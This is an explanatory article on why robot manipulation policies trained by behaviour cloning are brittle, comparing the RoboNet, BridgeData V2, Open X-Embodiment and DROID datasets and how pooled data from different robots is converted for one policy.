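# Shared robot datasets and whether scaling them makes robot policies less brittle

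## Why do robots trained on demonstrations fail when small things change?

Robots are commonly taught to grasp, move and use objects by example. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements, and a program learns from those records. Robots taught this way often do well in the room where they were taught but fail when someone moves the camera or changes the tablecloth. Since 2019, laboratories have pooled their recordings into shared datasets, chiefly RoboNet, BridgeData V2, Open X-Embodiment and DROID, partly in the hope of making robots less prone to these failures.

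### Learning by copying

Researchers call the learned program a policy. Several times a second, it takes in an observation and usually a written instruction, then outputs the next action. The observation is one or more camera images, often with the position of the arm. The action is typically a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of observations and actions recorded during one attempt at a task. It is called a demonstration if a person produced it by controlling the robot or a hand-held gripper.

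Behaviour cloning trains a policy on demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, the method that teaches a program to label photographs from examples with known answers. The input is what the robot's sensors registered at some moment, and the answer is whatever the person did next. For a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

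L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | o, ℓ; θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and the sum Σ runs over all N recorded moments. At each moment, o is the observation, ℓ is the instruction, a is the action the person took, and π(a | o, ℓ; θ) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so L falls as the policy assigns more probability to what the person did. Some policies output a single action instead of probabilities. Ebert, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained one such policy in *Bridge Data* by minimizing the squared distance between its action and the person's.

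The loss measures how closely the robot's actions match a person's at the recorded moments. It doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task or how it acts at any other moment.

### One carrot, one change at a time

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that had learned to put a carrot on a plate beside one toy sink in one laboratory, changing one thing at a time. They classify changes by their effect on the policy's inputs and on the motion it should produce. A visual change alters the images at the start of the task, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change means that an expert would have to move differently. Many changes are of more than one kind.

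The results below are for OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a policy built on a model already trained on web images and text. OpenVLA had been trained on a large mixture of Open X-Embodiment data. Gao and colleagues then trained it further on that mixture plus twenty demonstrations from the test scene, ten of the carrot task and ten of a similar task with a knife. They tested it five times under each condition.

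| What changes | Kind of shift | Successes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 5 |
| Camera position | visual | 0 |
| Lighting | visual | no trials |
| Colour of the sink (red) | visual | 3 |
| Distractor objects (corn, a salt shaker) | visual | 5 |
| Height of the work surface | visual and behavioural | 5 |
| Carrot slightly farther from the robot | visual and behavioural | 3 |
| A baby carrot instead of the original | visual and behavioural | 0 |
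| Wording: "lift carrot and place on plate" | semantic | 5 |
| Wording: "put the object that is on the counter on the plate" | semantic | 0 |
| A different arm or gripper | visual and behavioural | no trials |

With five attempts per row, a fall from five successes to three could easily be luck, but a fall from five to zero is much harder to explain that way. So the new camera position, the baby carrot and the roundabout wording clearly made this policy fail, while the effects of the sink colour and the carrot's position remain uncertain. The success with "lift carrot" is evidence that the policy used the instruction, because the same scene also served for the knife task and a policy that ignored the instruction would have had no basis for choosing which object to pick up.

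The camera row is the strangest from a human point of view, because only the image changes. The carrot, the plate and the arm are where they were, and the correct motion is the same. When the carrot sits farther away, both the image and the correct motion change, so the policy has to produce a reach that it may never have copied. Purely behavioural changes, such as a carrot that looks the same but is heavier or more slippery, pose a different problem because no single image reveals them. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini, and saying so in the instruction, changes the image, the words and the motion together.

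Moving to another kitchen would change most of these things at once. For that reason, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests policies in entirely new environments and with entirely new objects, and argues that success in real use depends on how the factors combine. Some evidence suggests that combining changes adds less difficulty than one might expect. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports 50.0% success with new distractor objects on a table with a new texture, against 52.8% with the new texture alone. In its simulated tasks, 16 of 21 pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change alone.

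### Why errors grow in control

Image classifiers also suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in which the model is used. But a classifier's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. If it mistakes a carrot for a parsnip in one photograph, it still receives the same next photograph and can classify that one correctly.

A policy's actions determine what its camera shows next. Suppose the gripper comes down a centimetre to the left of the carrot. Experienced operators seldom miss, so the demonstrations contain few or no images of a gripper there, and the policy has little or nothing to copy. Its next action is a poor guess that nudges the carrot. The carrot rolls, and the next image is even less like the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the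 documentation of this problem, called compounding error, to Pomerleau's 1988 work, at the start of imitation learning.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in an attempt and ε the probability of a wrong action, measured at the states the expert visits. Let J be the expected total cost of an attempt, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

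J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each of T steps, and in the worst case every later step, up to T of them, also goes wrong. For an attempt of 100 steps, the limit in the carrot trials, and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes. A classifier labelling 100 unrelated images at the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

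A change in the scene makes this worse from the first step because it raises ε. If new lighting raises the error rate from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, the classifier's expected mistakes rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and the policy's bound rises from 10 to 50. *Stable-BC* (2024) gives the example of an air-hockey robot. The puck arrives at a slightly unfamiliar angle, and the robot makes a slightly wrong move. That move takes the robot further from its training data, and it misses the puck.

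The bound describes the worst case, and on many tasks error grows more slowly. If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, and the policy has learned to act well in the states its own mistakes lead to, total error grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to train such a policy. The learner controls the robot, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the robot reaches, and the learner is then retrained on all the data collected so far. This works, but it needs an expert available while the robot runs, so it can't be done with old recordings alone.

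The theoretical results are in one respect worse for robot arms, because arms move by continuous amounts and a policy can almost never match these exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, on some problems, the error in use exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. The proof relies on the learner not knowing the physics. Two systems can look alike in the demonstrations yet need different corrections, so any smooth imitation of the expert destabilises one of them.

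That theorem covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add only simple noise, and current robot policies often fall outside it. Many use action chunking, carrying out several predicted actions before taking in a new observation. Diffusion policies, which are also common, generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that both techniques reduce the compounding of errors. They also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids it if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over the possible states and the expert's own corrections keep the system stable. This is a theoretical reason to want varied data, in addition to the need to handle visual changes such as new lighting or tablecloths.

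### Measuring brittleness

A policy is brittle if it loses much of its success after a change that would not trouble a person doing the same task. Xie and colleagues measure this with the generalization gap, which is a policy's success rate in conditions that match its training data (in-distribution) minus its success rate in changed conditions (out-of-distribution). Their robot picked up six kinds of object from a cabinet top, using a policy trained on over 115,000 demonstrations. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in familiar conditions, 83.3% under new lighting (a gap of about 8 points) and 45.8% with its head camera at a new angle (a gap of about 46 points). All of the training data came from a single head position, which probably explains the larger gap.

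To judge whether a policy has become less brittle, we need its success rates both with and without the change. Suppose a laboratory's old policy puts the carrot on the plate in 60% of attempts with the camera in its usual place and 30% with the camera moved, while a new policy succeeds in 85% and 55%. The new policy is better in both settings, but moving the camera still lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the moved-camera trials would see a rise from 30% to 55% and might mistake it for a gain in robustness.

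Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) met this problem when they compared 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second scores higher on both tests but is less robust, because its accuracy drops by 14 points instead of 5. The researchers therefore fitted a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy across ordinary models, and defined effective robustness as a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy β predicts. Robotics researchers rarely have enough comparable policies to fit such a curve, so they have to use the plain gap between standard and shifted performance.

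The gap is also a flawed measure. A policy that always fails has a gap of zero. Whether a policy has improved can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the original success rate. In the invented example, the old policy loses half of its success and the new one loses about 35%, so the new policy is an improvement when the gap is measured as a proportion. The gap also depends on how large a change the experimenter made. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a policy more sensitive to object position than to camera viewpoint, and least sensitive to table height, but notes that such a ranking depends on how far each factor moved. The new camera position in that study was about 2.5 feet from the old one.

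In simulation, the gaps between scores on original and altered tasks have been very large but have recently shrunk. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks in LIBERO, a popular benchmark, in seven ordinary ways. The policy π0, a VLA, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera changed and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% over all the altered ones, without any training on the alterations. *E0.5* (2026) reaches 88.78% on the altered tasks, also without training on the alterations. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, though other tests still show wide gaps. On *X2Real* (2026), a newer simulated benchmark, all four policies tested did worse in conditions unlike their training data, and one dropped from 53.9% to 34.3%.

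### One robot, one room, one task

Much of this brittleness is unsurprising given how laboratories used to collect data. When Dasari, Ebert and colleagues first proposed an open pool of robot recordings in *RoboNet* (2019), most robot learning experiments used one robot in one setting, and each new environment meant collecting data from scratch. Ebert and colleagues described the same practice two years later. The training data from such a project shows one camera angle and one table, and the loss doesn't penalize a policy for failing with any other.

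Language and vision researchers got more varied data by copying text and images from the web. Robotics has no equivalent source, because training a policy normally requires the action that went with each observation, and Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *DROID* that such records aren't available online to scrape. A web video of someone cooking shows the carrot moving but contains no motor commands for a robot arm. Someone has to buy the robot, carry it to a new place, make it safe there and operate it. Collecting DROID's 350 hours of data took 50 people a year. Researchers also arrange the scenes themselves, so the data tends to lack the accidental variety of backgrounds and lighting found in ordinary photographs.

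The obvious response is to pool datasets from different laboratories. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open X-Embodiment* that each laboratory's dataset may be too narrow, but that together they cover more variation in robots and environments. Ebert and colleagues add that coverage should help because a wide enough range of tasks and settings breaks accidental correlations between them. If every carrot demonstration comes from one kitchen, the kitchen's wallpaper predicts the right action as well as the carrot does, and a policy may come to rely on it (shortcut learning). If the carrot demonstrations come from fifty kitchens, the wallpaper no longer predicts the action.

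The coverage hypothesis thus has two parts: pooling data widens the range of conditions in the training set, and wider coverage makes policies less brittle. Image classification offers some encouragement, but it is limited. Of the methods Taori and colleagues examined, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and most of the accuracy gap remained. Some models trained on 100 times more data than the standard training set were no more robust. Either part of the hypothesis could fail for robots too. The first fails if the added data repeats the same conditions, since even a million new trajectories may include no new camera angles. The second fails if a policy trained on many angles still can't handle a new one.

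## What do the four main shared datasets contain?

The coverage hypothesis assumes that pooled data span a wider range of conditions than one laboratory's recordings, but how far that holds depends on what the laboratories recorded. The four main shared datasets appeared between 2019 and 2024, and each team tried to supply something that earlier collections lacked. RoboNet included many robots, the Bridge datasets added purposeful tasks, Open X-Embodiment combined dozens of existing datasets, and DROID was recorded with one kind of robot in hundreds of workspaces.

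### RoboNet

Dasari and colleagues modelled RoboNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Vision researchers routinely train a model on ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller problem, and the RoboNet team wanted roboticists to be able to do the same with robot data. Differences in hardware and layout between laboratories made this difficult, so the team collected data across many setups rather than imposing one.

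The initial release holds about 162,000 trajectories, or nearly 15 million video frames, from seven kinds of robot at four institutions. A Sawyer arm supplied 68,000, a Google robot 56,000, a two-armed Baxter 18,000, a Franka 7,900, a low-cost WidowX and a Fetch 5,000 each, and a Kuka 1,800. The Sawyer and the Google robot account for more than three quarters of the total. The Google and Fetch recordings and some of the Sawyer ones came from earlier projects.

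These robots moved without anyone steering them. On most of them, a program chose a small random movement at each step, and the arm carried it out within preset safety limits, with the gripper always pointing down, then stopped before the next one. Random motion often pushes objects but seldom picks them up, so for most of the data the team added a rule that closed the gripper whenever it came near the table and reopened it if it rose without holding anything. The Google robot made random pushing motions instead, and the Fetch explored only two horizontal directions.

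To collect data this way, a person only had to set up the program and occasionally bring new objects, so the team could put its effort into varying the surroundings. Dasari and colleagues used ten interchangeable table surfaces, ten gripper configurations (some with 3D-printed fingers) and 113 camera configurations. Lighting and camera exposure also differed between laboratories.

The trajectories have no goal, though. They show, for example, what happens to a cup when the gripper moves left, which helps in training a model to predict the next image. Dasari and colleagues trained such a model and used its predictions for planning. A policy trained on these trajectories by behaviour cloning would only learn to move at random. The team acknowledged that random collection limits how complex the interactions can be, and said it planned to add demonstrations.

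### The two Bridge datasets

In 2021, Ebert and colleagues, several of whom had worked on RoboNet, released the Bridge Dataset, which has the task goals that RoboNet lacked. It contains only 7,200 trajectories, but a person produced each one by moving a virtual-reality controller that the robot arm followed. The demonstrations cover 71 tasks, such as flipping a cup or putting a sweet potato in a pot, with 50 to 300 for each task. The dataset is called Bridge because it is meant to fill the gap between the data a new user can record and the data needed to train that user's robot.

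Ebert and colleagues also went back to a single kind of robot, a $2,900 WidowX 250 arm. They thought existing datasets were difficult to merge because their robots, sensors, time steps and collection methods all differed. They expected their own data to be most useful to people with the same or a similar arm, so they picked one that many laboratories could buy.

The team recorded in ten environments: four toy kitchens, five toy sinks and one real kitchen. The toys are children's play sets, which are cheap, sturdy and the right size for a small arm. Seven environments were at Berkeley and three at the University of Pennsylvania. At Berkeley, the collectors shifted the kitchen by up to 20 centimetres every 25 trajectories, and moved the adjustable cameras by up to 10 centimetres and 30 degrees. These camera shifts are small compared with the 2.5-foot (76-centimetre) shift in the 2026 evaluation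 described earlier.

The successor, *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023), is much larger, with 50,365 demonstrations in 24 environments, again on a WidowX 250, plus 9,731 trajectories from a scripted program. Demonstrators also no longer recorded a fixed list of tasks, as they had for the first dataset. If every recording in a given kitchen shows the same task, a policy can tell from the picture what to do and may learn to ignore its instruction.

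For BridgeData V2, the collector set out a scene, such as several foods, some utensils and a drawer, and then did any task the scene allowed, without putting things back between attempts. Crowd workers later watched what the robot had done and wrote the instructions. One scene therefore goes with many different instructions.

The scripted program picks up objects and puts them down in heavily randomised ways. It often fails, but it can run unattended. RAIL Berkeley, the laboratory that led the work, offers the demonstrations and scripted trajectories as separate downloads on its *BridgeData V2* project page, so users can leave the failures out.

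Most of the data comes from seven toy kitchens, and most of it shows pick-and-place, pushing or sweeping. The other environments include tabletops, toy sinks and a toy laundry machine, and the rarer skills include folding cloths, stacking blocks and closing zips. Walke and colleagues note that few of the tasks need much precision or force, and that all of the data came from a single institution. The second point seems inconsistent with the Pennsylvania recordings if the new dataset includes the old one, and the project page credits the Pennsylvania researchers as contributors.

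The full setup has one fixed camera looking over the robot's shoulder, two cameras that the collectors moved, and one on the wrist. The collectors changed the objects, the positions of the movable cameras and the position of the workspace every 50 trajectories. However, the team added cameras as the project went on, so most trajectories include only the fixed view. In those, the kitchen's position relative to the robot changes, but the camera stays in the same place relative to the arm. Walke and colleagues also used only the fixed view when they trained their own policies.

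### Open X-Embodiment

Walke and colleagues suggested multi-robot datasets as a next step, and O'Neill and colleagues published a large one the same year. They combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them to one file format, rather than recording new tasks under a common plan. Vuong and Sanketi (2023) announced the release for Google DeepMind in *Scaling up learning across many different robot types* and argued that collecting such a dataset takes more resources than any single laboratory has.

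Open X-Embodiment holds over a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, from single arms to two-armed robots and quadrupeds. Its sources include BridgeData and RT-1, a large set of demonstrations on Google's own robot.

The data is spread unevenly across the 22 embodiments. The Franka arm appears in the most datasets and the most distinct scenes, but most of the trajectories come from a few very large datasets, and xArm and Google robots contribute more trajectories than any other type. A policy trained on trajectories drawn at random from the pool would see mostly those robots, and much less of the Franka's varied scenes. O'Neill and colleagues trained their first policies on only nine of the 22 embodiments, because the dataset was still growing at the time.

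The tasks are also unevenly distributed. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract skills and objects from the written instructions and found 527 skills, most of them in the pick-and-place family. According to Vuong and Sanketi, the most frequent were picking, moving and pushing. Wiping and assembling are in what O'Neill and colleagues call the long tail, the many skills with few examples each.

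Each laboratory had recorded for its own purposes, so there was no common rule about when to move a camera or change rooms. Khazatsky and colleagues counted 311 scenes in the pool, or about five per dataset. They treated this small number of scenes as the main gap to fill. Adding more datasets of the usual kind would have added many trajectories but few new scenes.

### DROID

The DROID team, which shared many members with the earlier teams, used the same robot setup in many different places. Eighteen identical units went to 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. Each has a Franka Panda arm with a standard two-fingered gripper, mounted on a height-adjustable desk with wheels. Two cameras on adjustable tripods provide external views, and a third is mounted on the robot's wrist. The whole unit runs from one power cable, so people could roll it into an office or a home kitchen and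 start work.

Every session began with moving the robot to a new scene. The collector positioned the cameras for a good view and calibrated them with a printed checkerboard to establish where each one was relative to the arm. Then the collector typed in all the tasks that were possible in that scene. Before each attempt, the software picked one at random so that people wouldn't keep repeating the easy ones or reaching for the nearest object.

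From time to time, the software also prompted the collector to make a change, such as nudging the robot's base, moving a camera, changing the room lighting, or adding or removing an object. DROID is the only one of the four datasets in which a program prompted people, at random, to make several of the changes that break policies. The collector normally moved on to another scene after at most about 100 trajectories or 20 minutes of recording.

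The resulting dataset has 76,000 successful trajectories from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. The scenes include offices, industrial kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms, with the objects and backgrounds that were already there. Crowd workers wrote up to three instructions for each trajectory. The release also includes about 16,000 attempts that the collectors marked as failures, which are not counted in the 76,000.

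Some scenes contribute much more than others. The 20 with the most demonstrations hold 7,362 trajectories between them, almost a tenth of the dataset.

### The datasets side by side

The scene and verb counts in the table all come from Khazatsky and colleagues, who tried to apply one definition to every dataset. The averages per scene are calculated from their figures.

| | RoboNet | BridgeData V2 | Open X-Embodiment | DROID |
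|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Trajectories | 162,000 | 60,096 | 1.4 million | 76,000 |
| What moved the robot | random programs | people (84%), a script (16%) | varies by source | people |
| Kinds of robot | 7 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Institutions | 4 | 1 | 21 | 13 |
| Scenes | 10 | 24 | 311 | 564 |
| Trajectories per scene | 16,200 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 135 |
| Distinct verbs in instructions | no instructions | 82 | 217 | 86 |
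| Outside camera views | 113 configurations | mostly one fixed view | no overall count | 1,417 viewpoints |

The number of trajectories per scene is the most revealing row. Open X-Embodiment has roughly 18 times as many trajectories as DROID but only slightly more than half as many scenes. If a policy's robustness to a new kitchen depends on how many kitchens are in its training data, DROID should be more useful for that purpose, despite having fewer trajectories. Experiments are needed to test whether robustness depends on this.

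### Counting skills, scenes and trajectories

Not all of these numbers are as solid as they look, because research teams use the same words for different things.

BridgeData V2 has 13 skills by one count and 82 by another. Walke and colleagues counted 13 by grouping trajectories with similar motions. Putting a fork in a sink and putting a bowl on a stove are both pick-and-place, and opening and closing a drawer are one skill because one motion is the reverse of the other. Khazatsky and colleagues got 82 by extracting the verbs from the instructions and using the language model GPT-4 to remove synonyms and misspellings, so "open" and "close" count separately.

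Both counts are valid. The skill count measures how many kinds of movement a policy could learn, and the verb count is closer to the range of instructions it has met. BridgeData V2 and DROID are nearly equal when counted the same way, but comparing BridgeData V2's 13 skills with DROID's 86 verbs makes DROID's tasks seem over six times as varied. Open X-Embodiment's 527 skills likewise become 217 verbs in Khazatsky and colleagues' table.

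Their verb column gives the first Bridge Dataset four verbs, although Ebert and colleagues had listed 71 tasks. Walke and colleagues assigned that dataset four skills, so the verb count may have come from their table. If so, the rise from four verbs to 82 between the two Bridge datasets is partly an artefact of comparing skills with verbs. Under Walke and colleagues' own definition, the number of skills rose from four to 13.

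Places are also hard to count. The most striking disagreement is over RH20T, a 2023 dataset recorded on several robots. Walke and colleagues say it has 50 environments, while Khazatsky and colleagues say it has seven scenes. Khazatsky and colleagues treat a scene as new only if the robot's workspace changes substantially, for example when the robot moves to another corner of the kitchen. Rearranged objects, a different tablecloth or a moved camera don't count.

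Without that rule, their own total could have been nearly four times as high. DROID's software assigned a new scene number whenever a collector reported moving the robot or an outside camera, which produced 2,080 scene numbers. The team then compared scenes recorded by the same robot in the same building and merged the duplicates, leaving 564. This check missed cases in which two different robots had visited the same spot, but Khazatsky and colleagues still consider their total conservative.

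RoboNet's ten scenes may not meet the same standard. Dasari and colleagues list four laboratories, seven types of arena and ten interchangeable table surfaces, while Ebert and colleagues count seven domains in the dataset. If the ten scenes are the ten surfaces, most of them differ in little besides the table surface.

Even the number of trajectories depends on how they are counted. RH20T reported 110,000 because it counted each camera's recording separately, while Khazatsky and colleagues counted 13,000 distinct attempts. BridgeData V2's total includes scripted attempts that often fail, whereas DROID's excludes failures. According to RAIL Berkeley, BridgeData V2 trajectories average 38 steps at five steps a second, or under eight seconds, while DROID's 350 hours come to about 17 seconds per trajectory. So although DROID has only a quarter more trajectories than BridgeData V2, it has more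 than twice as much recorded time on these figures.

### What people can download now

The files that researchers train on don't always match the published descriptions. Another project page titled *BridgeData V2* lists 53,896 trajectories instead of 60,096, though it is probably an older version, since it doesn't mention the wrist camera. In the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, the entry for the Bridge portion of the Open X-Embodiment data lists 25,460 training and 3,475 test trajectories, less than half of the published total. Two policies described as "trained on Bridge" may therefore have used quite different amounts of data.

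DROID has had the most significant correction, to its camera calibrations. In *DROID Annotations*, a page on the dataset and model hosting site Hugging Face, the DROID team reports that the calibrations in the original release were noisy. The team has since produced more accurate ones for about 36,000 episodes, fewer than half of the total. Calibration accuracy matters little to a policy that works from images alone, but it matters more to a method that uses the camera's known position to relate the image to the arm, which is one possible way to cope with a moved camera.

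The first packaged release of DROID also contained only some of the instructions, and the same page now supplies three for each of about 75,000 successful episodes. A repackaged copy on Hugging Face lists 95,658 episodes in version 1.0.1, more than the roughly 92,000 successes and failures in the original description. Only 72,112 of them have publicly available raw video. NVIDIA (2026) has converted DROID to a newer file format that packs many episodes into each file.

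Open X-Embodiment was meant to keep growing, and O'Neill and colleagues still invite laboratories to contribute through a form on the project page. The page still describes the data as 60 datasets and 22 embodiments. RoboNet was also meant to grow through outside contributions, but its entry in TensorFlow's catalogue, now at version 4.0.1, has no release notes showing what changed.

### Which dataset is broad in which respect

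Researchers often call all four datasets diverse, but a dataset can be diverse in one respect and narrow in another. Khazatsky and colleagues also make this distinction, arguing that varied scenes may help a policy in new scenes, while varied tasks should help with new instructions and varied viewpoints with new camera angles.

Open X-Embodiment covers the widest range of robot bodies, followed by RoboNet. BridgeData V2 and DROID each use one type of arm, so a policy trained on either alone can't learn how the same task looks or moves on another. Open X-Embodiment also has the widest range of tasks. BridgeData V2 and DROID come next and are about equal, although BridgeData V2's tasks take place mostly in toy kitchens. RoboNet has no defined tasks.

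DROID has the widest range of scenes, and it also varies where objects are relative to the robot. Khazatsky and colleagues plotted the point at which the gripper first closes in each trajectory, and found that these points fill more of the space within the arm's reach than in other large datasets, where most of the action takes place on one tabletop. This matters because a new position changes the correct motion as well as the image, as with the carrot placed farther away.

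Objects are the hardest to compare. RoboNet's robots handled hundreds of them and BridgeData V2 has more than 100, but the datasets don't share a counting method. Pushing an object at random also gives a policy different experience from using it for a purpose. DROID's collectors mostly used the objects they found in each place and looked for scenes with some clutter, so its objects and backgrounds are probably closer to those of an ordinary home.

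DROID again has the most viewpoints, at 1,417. RoboNet's 113 camera configurations were many for 2019, and the cameras in Open X-Embodiment differ considerably between sources. But DROID's viewpoints are spread over 564 scenes, or about two and a half per scene. Since every unit had two outside cameras, a policy trained on DROID probably sees many of the scenes from only a few angles each.

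## How can one policy learn from robots with different bodies?

A pool of recordings can train a single policy only if every recording fits the same inputs and outputs, and the original recordings don't. One laboratory logs the angles of seven joints, another logs how far the gripper moved, and a third has two arms and three cameras. The same reach for a carrot is therefore recorded as lists of numbers with little in common.

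Dasari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by defining every RoboNet action as a change in the gripper's position and rotation, plus a number for opening or closing it. They preferred gripper movements to joint angles because arms with different numbers of joints can all move a gripper ten centimetres to the left. O'Neill and colleagues had a harder job with Open X-Embodiment because its recordings already existed. Many later designs change one or another step of the conversion they used for the RT-X policies in 2023.

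### One file format

Every dataset in the pool uses RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), a format that Ramos, Girgin and colleagues proposed in *RLDS* (2021). An RLDS dataset is a collection of episodes, each an ordered list of steps. A step holds an observation, an action, a reward and a discount, though behaviour cloning doesn't need the last two. Flags mark the first and last steps. Many older datasets stored pairs of states and actions without their order. A policy needs that order if it takes in several past images or predicts several future actions.

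RLDS allows any number of cameras and actions of any shape, so it can store data from very different robots without losing anything. But it standardizes only where a program finds the action, so the numbers in it can still mean different things.

The format also depends on TensorFlow. Most current reinforcement-learning code uses other software and doesn't otherwise need it (*Minari*, 2026). LeRobot, a toolkit for the rival library PyTorch, is one alternative. MolmoAct2, an open VLA, drew on 1,222 public LeRobot datasets from 377 contributors (Fang, Duan and colleagues, *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, 2026).

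### Seven numbers and 256 bins

O'Neill and colleagues took one camera view from each dataset and resized the images to a common resolution. They converted each action to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. They normalised each dataset's actions using that dataset's own statistics, then divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins. An eighth number, also with 256 bins, marks the end of the attempt.

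The policy therefore picks one bin for each number, much as a language model picks the next word. The chosen bin is called a token.

Suppose robot A's recorded sideways movements range from −2 to +2 cm per step and robot B's from −10 to +10 cm. Normalisation rescales both ranges to between −1 and +1. A 1 cm movement on A and a 5 cm movement on B both become 0.5, which falls in bin 192 if the bins are numbered 0 to 255.

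| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded range per step | −2 to +2 cm | −10 to +10 cm |
| Movement produced by token 192 | about 1 cm | about 5 cm |
| Token for a 1 cm movement | 192 | 140 |
| Width of one bin | 0.16 mm | 0.78 mm |

When the policy outputs token 192, the software reverses the scaling for whichever robot is connected. Scaling each robot separately lets one that makes small movements use all 256 bins. If both robots used B's range, A's movements would fall into about 51 bins. However, the same physical movement now has a different token on each robot.

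Bin width also depends on how the range is set. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the earlier RT-2 policy used the smallest and largest recorded values as the limits. A single faulty reading of +100 cm on robot B would then widen each bin from 0.78 to 4.3 mm. OpenVLA instead divides the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles, so a few outliers have little effect.

### Inferring the robot from the image

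The RT-X conversion left some important differences between datasets. Each dataset kept its own coordinate frame, so a positive first number might mean "away from the robot" in one and "to the left" in another. Some datasets give the position the gripper should reach, while others give a relative movement or a speed. Camera positions relative to the arm also vary. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the same seven numbers may produce very different motions on different robots.

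But an RT-X policy receives only recent images and an instruction, with no label for the robot. It has to infer, mostly from the images, which robot it is controlling and which convention applies.

This inference is useful because nobody has to describe each setup by hand, and because images show things that a robot's name doesn't, such as where the camera is. RoboNet relied on the same idea. Its actions are relative to the robot's base and its cameras are uncalibrated, so a model has to work out from earlier frames where the camera is relative to the base. If the last command to move left moved the gripper up in the image, the next one will probably do the same.

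Inferring the action convention from camera images also makes a policy fragile. A laboratory's table and wallpaper identify its dataset as reliably as the arm does, so the policy may use them to choose a convention. Suppose it is controlling robot A, but a new tablecloth resembles the one in robot B's laboratory. To move 1 cm, the policy outputs token 140, which is correct for robot B but moves robot A's gripper only 2 mm. If it instead uses robot A's convention on robot B, the gripper moves 5 cm instead of 1 cm. If the coordinate frames differ too, the arm moves in the wrong direction.

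Recognising the arm doesn't always tell a policy which joint-angle convention to use. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports that datasets recorded on the same model of robot can define its joint angles differently. When two datasets use the same arm but different conventions, the background may be the best available clue to which convention applies. A policy that relies on the background fits its training data correctly, but it will be fragile when the background changes.

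### RT-1-X and RT-2-X

O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing designs on the converted data. RT-1-X is small, with 35 million parameters (adjustable numbers). A vision network already trained on ImageNet processes 15 recent images, and the instruction adjusts the features it extracts. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, then outputs the action tokens.

RT-2-X is a VLA with up to 55 billion parameters. It outputs each action as a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", so training it on robot data required no change to its architecture. Its co-training mix was about half web images and text and half robot data. The model was too large to run locally, so the robot queried it over a network.

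Model size mattered because one set of parameters had to control nine kinds of robot. The smaller RT-1-X underfitted the largest datasets, but the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X did not.

Both designs accept one camera view and output one arm's gripper movement. They cannot control a second arm or take input from a wrist camera or force sensor, so later teams had to change the inputs and outputs.

### Separate modules or shared slots

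*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy with detachable parts. Small input modules turn each camera image or instruction into tokens, a shared Transformer processes them, and an output module (a "head") produces the actions. If a dataset has no wrist camera, the Transformer ignores the tokens for that camera. To use a new sensor or a different kind of action, a laboratory attaches a new module and fine-tunes the policy, keeping the Transformer's pretrained parameters.

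However, Octo's pretraining data was less varied than this flexibility suggests, because Ghosh and colleagues reduced the differences between robots partly by leaving data out. They excluded datasets that didn't record relative gripper movements, and converted every gripper command so that 1 means open and 0 means closed. OpenVLA also left data out, keeping only single-arm datasets with gripper control and at least one external camera.

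Some policies still use separate heads for different robots. *DyPES-VLA* (2026) combines a shared vision-language model with an action head that has specialised parts for each embodiment. But *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) argues that separate heads hide what robots' actions have in common. Even if two robots close their grippers in the same way, each head has to learn the motion from its own robot's data.

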